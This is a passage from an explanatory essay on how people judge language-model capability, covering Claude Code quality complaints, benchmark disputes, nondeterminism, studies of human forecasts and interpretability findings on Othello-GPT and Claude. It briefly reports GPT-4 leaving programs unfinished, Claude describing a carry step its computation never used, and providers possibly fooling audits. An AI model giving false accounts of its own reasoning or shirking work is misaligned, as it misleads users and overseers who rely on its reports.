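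The change in behaviour had other possible causes too. In March, the user went from at most three simultaneous sessions to ten or more, spread over ten projects. InfoQ thought the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the logs end on April 1, so they cover only about a week of the caching bug and none of the period when the instruction to be brief was in effect.

In a note at the end of the analysis, Claude wrote that it "cannot tell from the inside" whether it was thinking deeply. This is another self-report and doesn't measure how deeply Claude was thinking, but it fits the introspection research better than a confident diagnosis would have.

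### A benchmark that seemed to prove it

In April, BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, said it had proved that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", gaming slang for deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The post spread widely, BeInCrypto reports. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft then pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. Scores on the six shared tasks had barely changed, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*.

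Most of the apparent drop therefore came from the 24 new tasks. The claim was easy to believe because it coincided with real faults in Claude Code. The comparison could not have confirmed those faults, but it was no evidence against them.

### How far to trust the company's account

In both episodes, users detected a real change before the company explained it, but many misidentified the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a wider pattern in which people blame the model for changes in the surrounding software or infrastructure. A company investigated and confirmed these changes, but people can also perceive a decline when nothing has changed. If a tool succeeds on 90% of tasks, 59% of new users will see it succeed on their first five tasks (0.9⁵), and their first failures will look like a deterioration.

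Anthropic wrote both reports, and it had a commercial reason to deny giving paying customers less than they had bought. Its assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models also depends on a narrow meaning of "models", because the company lowered the default effort on purpose, knowing that this would reduce quality somewhat. InfoQ quoted some commenters who suspected that Anthropic cleared old reasoning to save money rather than time. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was scarce across the industry, which makes this suspicion reasonable but doesn't confirm it.

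The reports are still good evidence for the causes they list. In them, the company admits embarrassing mistakes and gives dates that users could compare with when their own problems started and ended. The reports are weaker evidence that there were no other causes, as the omission of adaptive thinking shows. The April report also does not address Reddit users' complaints that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a smaller model. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

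### The winter theory

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, leaving programs unfinished or telling users to complete them. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said it had not updated the model since November 11. That December, some users proposed that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in winter. ChatGPT's harness included the current date in the model's input, so the season could in principle have affected its responses.

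The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the date affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers by giving it the same programming task with a date in either May or December. Across 477 answers for each month, the December answers were about 5% shorter, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. When the researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the test, the difference was not statistically significant.

A failed replication doesn't rule out a small effect, but even Lynch's result, in which answers were 5% shorter, could not explain the complaints about unfinished programs. The length of an answer is also a poor measure of effort. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce laziness, but it never published a cause.

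### Why identical prompts give different answers

Even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers usually explain this by starting with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Graphics chips do many calculations at once, and developers supposed that the results were added up in whatever order they finished.

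In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Willison (2025) says he believed this too, until the AI company Thinking Machines published a better explanation in September 2025. The rounding is real, but a pass through a language model usually contains no addition whose order depends on which calculation finishes first. The variation comes instead from the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using the server. With a different batch size, the software may add the same numbers in a different order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference in rounding can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token.

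Thinking Machines asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used software that added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

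A developer who noticed that answers changed at busy times could therefore be right that load caused the change but wrong to infer rationing. This mechanism makes answers different, but it gives no reason to expect them to be worse.

### What outsiders would need to see

Each suspected cause predicts a different pattern, so outsiders could separate many of them with the right comparison:

| Suspected cause | What an outsider would expect to find |
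|---|---|
| New or compressed weights | Answers change through the API too, with every setting fixed |
| Lower default effort | Quality recovers when the user selects high effort |
| Deleted reasoning | The problem appears only in sessions resumed after a long break |
| New hidden instructions | Quality recovers when the old instructions are put back |
| Faulty servers | Identical requests do well on some servers and badly on others |
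| Rationing by load | Reasoning gets shorter at busy times, with the model and effort fixed |

To make these comparisons, a tester has to run the same tasks repeatedly before and after a suspected change, through both the product and the API. BridgeMind's retest didn't even use a fixed set of tasks. The tester also has to know which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered questions that Claude Fable 5 had refused. Counting the refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on one test suite only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but drastically reduced its scores in subjects where it often refused.

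Statistical tests can help detect a substituted model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. If both come from the same model, the service's answer should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's answers. Outsiders can do this for models with public weights, but nobody outside Anthropic has a trusted copy of Claude. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions, or mix answers from the real model with those from a cheaper one.

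Providers could remove much of this guesswork by attaching the model version, effort setting, version of the hidden instructions and number of reasoning tokens to each answer. benvanik asked Anthropic for the token counts, which would have let users date the February drop directly instead of estimating it from signatures. An auditor checking for routing errors would also need the company's server records. Only internal documents could show whether the company had changed a setting to save users time or to save itself money.

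## Does technical knowledge make people better judges of capability?

One might expect people who know how language models work to predict their behaviour better than people who don't. Most of the public has the mechanism wrong. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer the survey counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed the survey's public data and found that regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database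 and 27% choosing next-word guessing.

The "correct" option is incomplete because it leaves out post-training and the harness. A chatbot with web search does look things up before it answers, so someone who had watched ChatGPT search the web might reasonably have picked the database as the closest option.

Mishra suspects that people who believe the database explanation trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but the survey included no questions about what chatbots can do, so it can't show whether the 28% would predict a chatbot's successes and failures any better than the 45%.

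### Betting on GPT-4's answers

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players see a question and its answer, then give the probability that GPT-4 will get it right. Carlini had the impression that most people who speak confidently about what language models can't do, or could never do, don't know what current models can do.

The game scored forecasts by log loss, the same kind of penalty used in pretraining. If a player gives GPT-4 a probability p of success, the loss is −ln p when it succeeds and −ln(1 − p) when it fails. A forecast of 90% has a loss of 0.11 if GPT-4 succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. A forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.69 either way.

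Suppose a player gives GPT-4 a 90% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, and it answers seven correctly. The player's average loss is (7 × 0.105 + 3 × 2.303)/10, or about 0.76. That is worse than the 0.69 of a player who knows nothing about GPT-4 and says 50% every time. If the first player had said 70% every time, the average loss would have been 0.61.

A stored results page from Carlini's site lists other players' average losses on 28 questions. On 26, the average was worse than 0.69. The two exceptions were the capital of France (0.12) and a problem in integration by parts (0.56). The question about choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe had an average loss of 2.22. The mean across all 28 questions was about 1.40, the loss for assigning a 25% probability to what actually happened.

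This doesn't prove that most players did worse than someone who always said 50%, because a few overconfident answers can raise an average sharply. The highest single loss on the page is 6.908, which comes from giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.1%. If nine players lose 0.36 each on a question and a tenth loses 6.908, the average is 1.01, even though nine of the ten did better than the 0.69 they would have lost by saying 50%.

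The players also chose to take part. Carlini asked readers to send in questions that revealed "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", and if he chose the original questions the same way, they were harder to forecast than ordinary requests. The game did not measure players' expertise or their beliefs about how GPT-4 works, so it can't show whether the more knowledgeable players made better forecasts.

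### From one answer to the next

People usually decide what to use a model for after trying it on a few things. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from what they have seen a model do. Their term "human generalization function" describes what someone believes about a model's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

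They measured it by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them a model's response to a different question, and letting them revise their estimate. If b(x) is the first estimate for question x, and b(x | x′) is the estimate after seeing the response to question x′, the change in belief is

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x).

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change it and used more of those. The model also predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

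These generalizations can make a stronger model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A person who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably assume that it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier. If that person gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong. The first model gets none wrong, because its user trusts it only with arithmetic.

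The assumption works well for people, since students usually learn single-variable calculus first. Similar expectations failed for real models. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

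The researchers then compared eight models with the beliefs people would be expected to form about them. When confidence in a wrong answer counted the same as doubt about a right one, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. They also scored the models for a cautious user, who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure it would answer correctly. By that measure GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first, with 0.392. That gap is small, and the comparison used only 500 pairs of questions. The beliefs were also the small language model's predictions, because the survey had asked people about unnamed models.

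The participants were online workers recruited through Prolific. Developers who had seen many models fail at easy tasks might generalise more cautiously, but the study didn't test this.

### People who say they understand AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 American adults solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They then completed a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI, and those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their scores more.

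The correlation of 0.21 is weak evidence that technical knowledge makes people worse judges. Self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and the correlation compares two things people reported about themselves. A confident person may rate both their knowledge and their test score highly, whether or not they know anything about AI. And since the questionnaire came last, people who thought they had done well may have rated their knowledge more generously.

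A second study, with 452 participants, offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment and added a group that worked without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group got 13.3 problems right and estimated 17.1, and the other group got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four problems. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, presents the research as showing that people overestimate themselves more when they use AI, but only the first study suggested this, and it compared ChatGPT users with people from an older study. The researchers didn't give the second study's control group the questionnaire about AI, so the data can't show whether self-described experts also overestimate themselves when they work without ChatGPT.

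The first study also asked participants to judge capability directly by guessing how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve by itself. Their average guess was 16.5 before the test and 17.7 after it, but ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. The guesses varied so much that some people must have entered impossible scores above 20, which inflated the averages. But guesses also rose from 16.5 to 17.7 among participants who had solved exactly 14 problems, and their guesses show no sign of impossible scores. Working through 20 problems with ChatGPT thus left people overestimating it more. They had read many fluent explanations, and the procedure did not include feedback on which answers were wrong.

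In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. The study is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because its questionnaire measured only what people think they know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found a similar difference between claimed and tested knowledge in a survey of Americans. The views on regulation of people who called themselves advanced or expert were closer to those of low scorers on its knowledge test than to those of high scorers.

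### Developers who misjudged their own speed

No questionnaire is needed to establish that professional programmers have technical knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR of 16 developers working on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

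| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before starting | 24% less |
| Developers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80. The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown contradicts the estimates, which were all of a speedup.

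The developers' experience couldn't easily correct them, because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They may have noticed how quickly the tool produced code and given less weight to the time spent waiting for it or fixing the results.

The experts' forecasts are the closest the trial came to testing technical knowledge. The machine learning experts came from leading AI companies and university departments, and presumably knew much more about language models than the economists did. Both groups received detailed information about the trial and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, yet their average forecasts were almost identical. Knowing about the models may not help much here, because the answer depends heavily on how people work. Both groups may also have relied on the same earlier studies, which had found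 that AI sped up programmers on simpler tasks. We can't tell from the trial whether a folk theory caused the error, because nobody recorded how the forecasters thought the models worked.

METR (2026) has since found signs that the tools now speed developers up. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Tasks took the returning developers about 18% less time with AI and the new ones about 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the real speed-up is larger. The belief that AI saves time may therefore have become true, but this doesn't make the developers' estimates of their own work in early 2025 more accurate.

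People can misjudge the size of an effect and still have some idea of where it will be largest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the newer data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

### Feeling that one understands

Technical people can also misread the tools that are supposed to explain a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied whether data scientists could use these tools to find common problems in data and models. They observed 11 data scientists using the tools and surveyed another 197. The tools drew charts of how much each input, such as a person's age, contributed to a model's prediction. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts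 showed. Some saw suspicious patterns and invented reasons why the patterns made sense.

The data scientists worked professionally with ordinary prediction models like these, which are much simpler than language models. Their training let them construct a plausible explanation of a chart, but it did not ensure that they checked the explanation.

Psychologists call the more general problem the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it, asked people in 2002, mostly students, to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and locks, and then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Participants rated their understanding lower afterward, because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures,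 such as baking cookies. People can easily tell whether they know a capital, but they can mistake familiarity with a device's parts for an understanding of how the parts work together.

Language models seem likely to produce the same illusion. An informed observer can name tokens, weights, attention and post-training, and can correctly say that the model predicts the next token, but this isn't enough to work out whether it will solve a particular problem. Rozenblit and Keil's test would be easy to adapt. Observers would rate their understanding, explain step by step how a model gets from a given prompt to a given answer, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop in the ratings would show that the feeling of understanding was unreliable, but it wouldn't show that the observers' forecasts were bad, because people may accurately predict what a system will do without being able to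 explain how it works.

### What teaching can change

Several results suggest that technical knowledge helps. McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict errors that few people would have guessed, and domain experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the AI results that later occurred. Trials in which researchers teach people technical material could provide better evidence, because the researchers control what people learn.

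Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. The pupils also practised writing prompts and checking answers. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested prompts, half of which left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who had not attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question about 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their own final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

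The 116 pupils were assigned to groups by class timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also combined an explanation of the mechanism with practice, and the practice alone might have produced the improvement. Pupils' self-reported familiarity with AI and trust in it had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores, which is relevant to the Fernandes studies.

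Other trials have been less encouraging. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, whose title states that a short course "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and prompting to address a model's tendency to agree with its user. After the lesson, the model's advice copied users' wrong rankings less often, but users' mistakes still appeared in its replies. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model during its training. The exercise raised their average AI literacy score to 55.2, compared with 51.4 in a control group of similar size. The score was again self-reported, so it doesn't show that they could predict a model's behaviour any better.

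Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested something closer to forecasting. They studied lessons that tell people which kinds of question a model often gets wrong, without explaining why. A pattern of errors is worth teaching if it is common enough to matter and reliable enough to act on, which they measure with two ratios:

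coverage = (errors that fit the pattern) / (all of the model's errors)

error ratio = (errors that fit the pattern) / (correct answers that fit the pattern)

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test that has 60 questions involving fractions. If it gets 20 of the fraction questions wrong and 40 right, the pattern has a coverage of 20% (20 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong to 40 right). A person who knows only that a question involves fractions should then expect the model to fail one time in three.

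An earlier team had taught people such patterns and found that the teaching didn't help them answer more questions correctly when working with a language model. Stringham and colleagues argue that this is a poor test of the lesson, because someone may realise that the model will probably fail and still be unable to solve the problem without it. When they instead measured how well people predicted the model's successes and failures, the teaching helped.

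This is direct evidence that instruction can improve judgments of capability, but people learned a record of the model's behaviour, which can become outdated quickly. On one set of school mathematics problems, five patterns met the researchers' standard for GPT-3.5 Turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one pattern met it, and that pattern covered 11.2% of the errors. Someone who had learned the older model's five patterns would have avoided using GPT-4o on many questions it could answer.

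### Measuring the theory and the forecast together

Almost no study measures both people's beliefs about how a model works and the accuracy of their forecasts of its performance. Of these two topics, the Searchlight survey covered only the first, while Carlini asked only about performance, as did Vafa and colleagues. Fernandes and colleagues came closest. In their first study, the same people rated their own technical understanding and guessed ChatGPT's score. The paper reports how that understanding related to people's estimates of their own scores, but not to their guesses about ChatGPT's. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the missing relationship.

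A better study would recruit developers, AI researchers, forecasters and heavy users, and first find out what each of them believes. The researchers could describe situations in which different theories predict different results, and ask, for example, whether a chatbot with its memory switched off will know a name that the user mentioned in another chat, or whether correcting an error will change the answer that other users get the next day. Self-ratings would not be enough, nor would a question that offers "guesses the next word" as the right answer, since people can recognise the phrase without knowing what follows from it. Participants would also write a step-by-step explanation, and rate their understanding before and after writing it.

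They would then forecast how a named model, with specified tools, settings and memory, will do on unpublished tasks. For some tasks the theories would predict different results, such as a common cipher and a rare one, or a fact in a famous text and one in an obscure text. The other tasks would be controls, for which the theories predict the same result. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers would run each task many times and compare the forecasts with the success rate.

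Log loss would be a suitable score, but the study should also report medians and a measure that extreme answers can't dominate, such as the average squared error. The baseline should be harder to beat than always saying 50%, such as a forecast based only on the model's published test results, because an expert may do well just by having read them. Experts may also do well because they have used the model more, so the researchers should record how much each participant had used it. Participants would also forecast some questions unrelated to AI, to separate technical knowledge from general forecasting skill. If the true correlation were as small as the one Fernandes and colleagues found, the study would need about 175 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 780.

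Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that the theory caused the better forecasts, so the study should also randomly assign participants to learn how the model works, to study a list of its past successes and failures, or to read something unrelated. Everyone would then forecast how the model would do on new tasks, and again several months later for a newer model. The list would probably help more than the explanation at first, as it did in Stringham and colleagues' study, and then lose much of its value when the model changed. If an accurate explanation of how the model works is useful, the people who learned it should keep more of their advantage with the newer model.

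## Does looking inside the network settle the matter?

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to find out how it produces its outputs. If they could do this reliably, nobody would have to infer a model's mechanism from slogans, test scores or the model's descriptions of itself. They have overturned some folk theories, including a few of their own, but they have also produced convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong.

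### Reading activity and changing it

For every token, each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activity. In probing, they record this activity on many inputs and train a separate program, the probe, to predict from the recorded activity some property of the input, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activity contains information about that property.

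However, the network may not use that information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might manage it, but the pond does nothing with the word. A powerful probe might also calculate the property on its own, from traces of the input that remain in the network's activity.

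In an intervention, researchers change the activity inside a network while it is running and see whether the output changes. Suppose they alter the numbers that a probe reads as a black disc until the probe reads them as a white one. If the network then outputs moves that suit a white disc, those numbers must have affected its output. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, for the same reason that an experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation. It is most convincing when the researchers predict the new output in advance, because damaging almost any part of a network will change its output somehow.

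### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods is on the Othello network, often called Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues created it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) and, for comparison, also probed an untrained network with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer for reading the squares. A linear probe only weights and adds the numbers, while a nonlinear probe is a small network that can do more calculation of its own.

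| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so the probes did much better than chance even on an untrained network. Random calculations preserve some information about the moves. The drop in error from 25.4% to 1.7%, rather than the low error rate alone, is therefore the evidence that training produced a representation of the board.

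Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, versus 2.68 without the intervention. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, versus 2.59. A network that only repeated familiar sequences would not be expected to predict the right moves for an impossible board.

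Because linear probes had done badly, the first researchers wrongly concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work well if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network plays both sides, so it tracks whose disc is on a square relative to the player about to move. The first researchers had looked for the categories that a person watching the game would use. The correction also made it less likely that the probe was working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* raises about the original result.

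The network seems to use its narrow rules to work out the board as well as to choose moves. One neuron, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers usually correct its errors. The rule also covers only that part of the board, so the network needs other rules elsewhere, whereas a person would apply one rule for flipping discs everywhere.

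### How far the board representation extends

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. The researchers assigned each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, retrained the networks on a few labelled games, and looked at how they labelled the rest. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relied on the board would give those sequences the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one without that training scored 0.708. Othello training raised the scores of four other kinds of network, but none reached 0.7.

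When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to write out the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered enough of the board for the task they were originally trained on. In a similar experiment, a transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. After the researchers retrained it to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

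These results are compatible with the interventions by Li and colleagues, because a network can use a representation of the board to choose legal moves without using it for anything else. Even its use in choosing moves has to be checked in each model. In the game-playing models that *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined, the changes in activity that most affected the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that most affected the next move. The probe also matched the true state of the game better than the model's own predictions did.

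Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found evidence that the Othello result isn't peculiar to one network. The seven language models they trained on the game learned very similar features of the board, but this similarity doesn't show how much each model relies on those features.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers still debate whether such networks learn causal representations of the world or surface statistics. But it also describes growing agreement on a modest definition of a "world model": an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further, citing the Othello work to support the view that language models understand the world to some extent. *Map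 Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to make predictions, but argues that calling this a world model does not justify any larger claim.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that a model planned ahead when it wrote rhyming poems. The company's researchers had expected to confirm that it didn't, and many people assume that a model can't plan ahead if it writes one token at a time.

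Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They used the copy to trace which features contributed to an output, then tested that explanation by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

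In one poem, the first line ended with "grab it" and Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then find a last word that both rhymed and made sense. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. These changes affected the last word only if the researchers made them at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it, such as "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit.

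The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans. But even one clear case refutes the claim that predicting the next token rules out planning. Choosing a rhyme a few words early is very different from planning a week's work, though, and such a case doesn't show how far ahead Claude can plan.

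### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model that gives the answer to 36 + 59 without writing out any steps might have memorised it. A complete table of sums for pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries. The model might instead use the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In that method, the tens digit can't be worked out until the carry is known.

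Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude used neither method. It worked along two routes at once:

- The approximate route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "the sum is near 92".
- The last-digit route combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produced "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Each route raises the probability of the answers that fit it, and 95 gets strong support from both, without the network literally comparing distances.

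The memorisation story is partly right, because the last-digit route works like a small table of one-digit sums, which most people also know by heart. But each entry applies to any pair of numbers with those last digits, even outside arithmetic problems. Claude used the same 6 + 9 feature to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995, counting from 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which a stored answer to "36 + 59" could not explain.

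The school method doesn't fit either, since the researchers found no step that carried a 1. Yet when they asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had carried the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing and developed its actual method separately during training. As with chains of thought that leave out a hint, the explanation didn't accurately describe the calculation.

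### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Claude's method is not unusual. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, including Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They first replaced the activity of individual components with activity from a different problem to find which ones affected the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of the correct answers.

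The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule that a person could recognise. One neuron in Llama 3 responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder after division. No single rule gives 158, but the small effects of many neurons can add up to it.

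The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The models still solved many of the affected problems because other rules supported the same answer. The models made mistakes because the rules that applied gave the right answer too little support, not because too few rules applied.

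This partly supports Ted Chiang, who took ChatGPT's trouble with large numbers as a sign that it had not learned the principles of arithmetic. These models lacked a single general procedure, but their partial rules also covered problems they may not have seen in training, which a blurred copy of the training text would not do.

Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving models' mathematical ability might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Their experiments do not establish this, because they tested only problems with two numbers, mostly below 1,000, which the models had to answer immediately. The software also turned each number into a single token, and the researchers accept that models which receive numbers digit by digit might work differently. A model that writes out its working can apply the same partial rules to one small step at a time. Partial rules can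 also be very reliable, since Othello-GPT's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

### Keeping track of what characters believe

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them stories in which a character doesn't know what someone else has done. Language models pass some of these tests and fail others. Millière and Buckner cite work in which small changes to the stories greatly reduced GPT-3's success. The scores alone can't show whether a model tracks beliefs or matches patterns from familiar stories.

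In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked inside three open models, with between 14 billion and 405 billion parameters, for the method they use to track characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes her container holds.

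The researchers proposed that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. When it reaches the question, it uses the labels for Carla and her container to find the label "second drink". It then follows that label back to the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

They tested this by copying activity from another story, in which the order was reversed and the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. In Llama 3 70B, copying activity from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the answer was already there. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer". That was wrong for both stories, but the theory predicted it, because the copied pointer meant "first drink" and the first drink in the original story was beer. This result is hard to explain without some kind of pointer.

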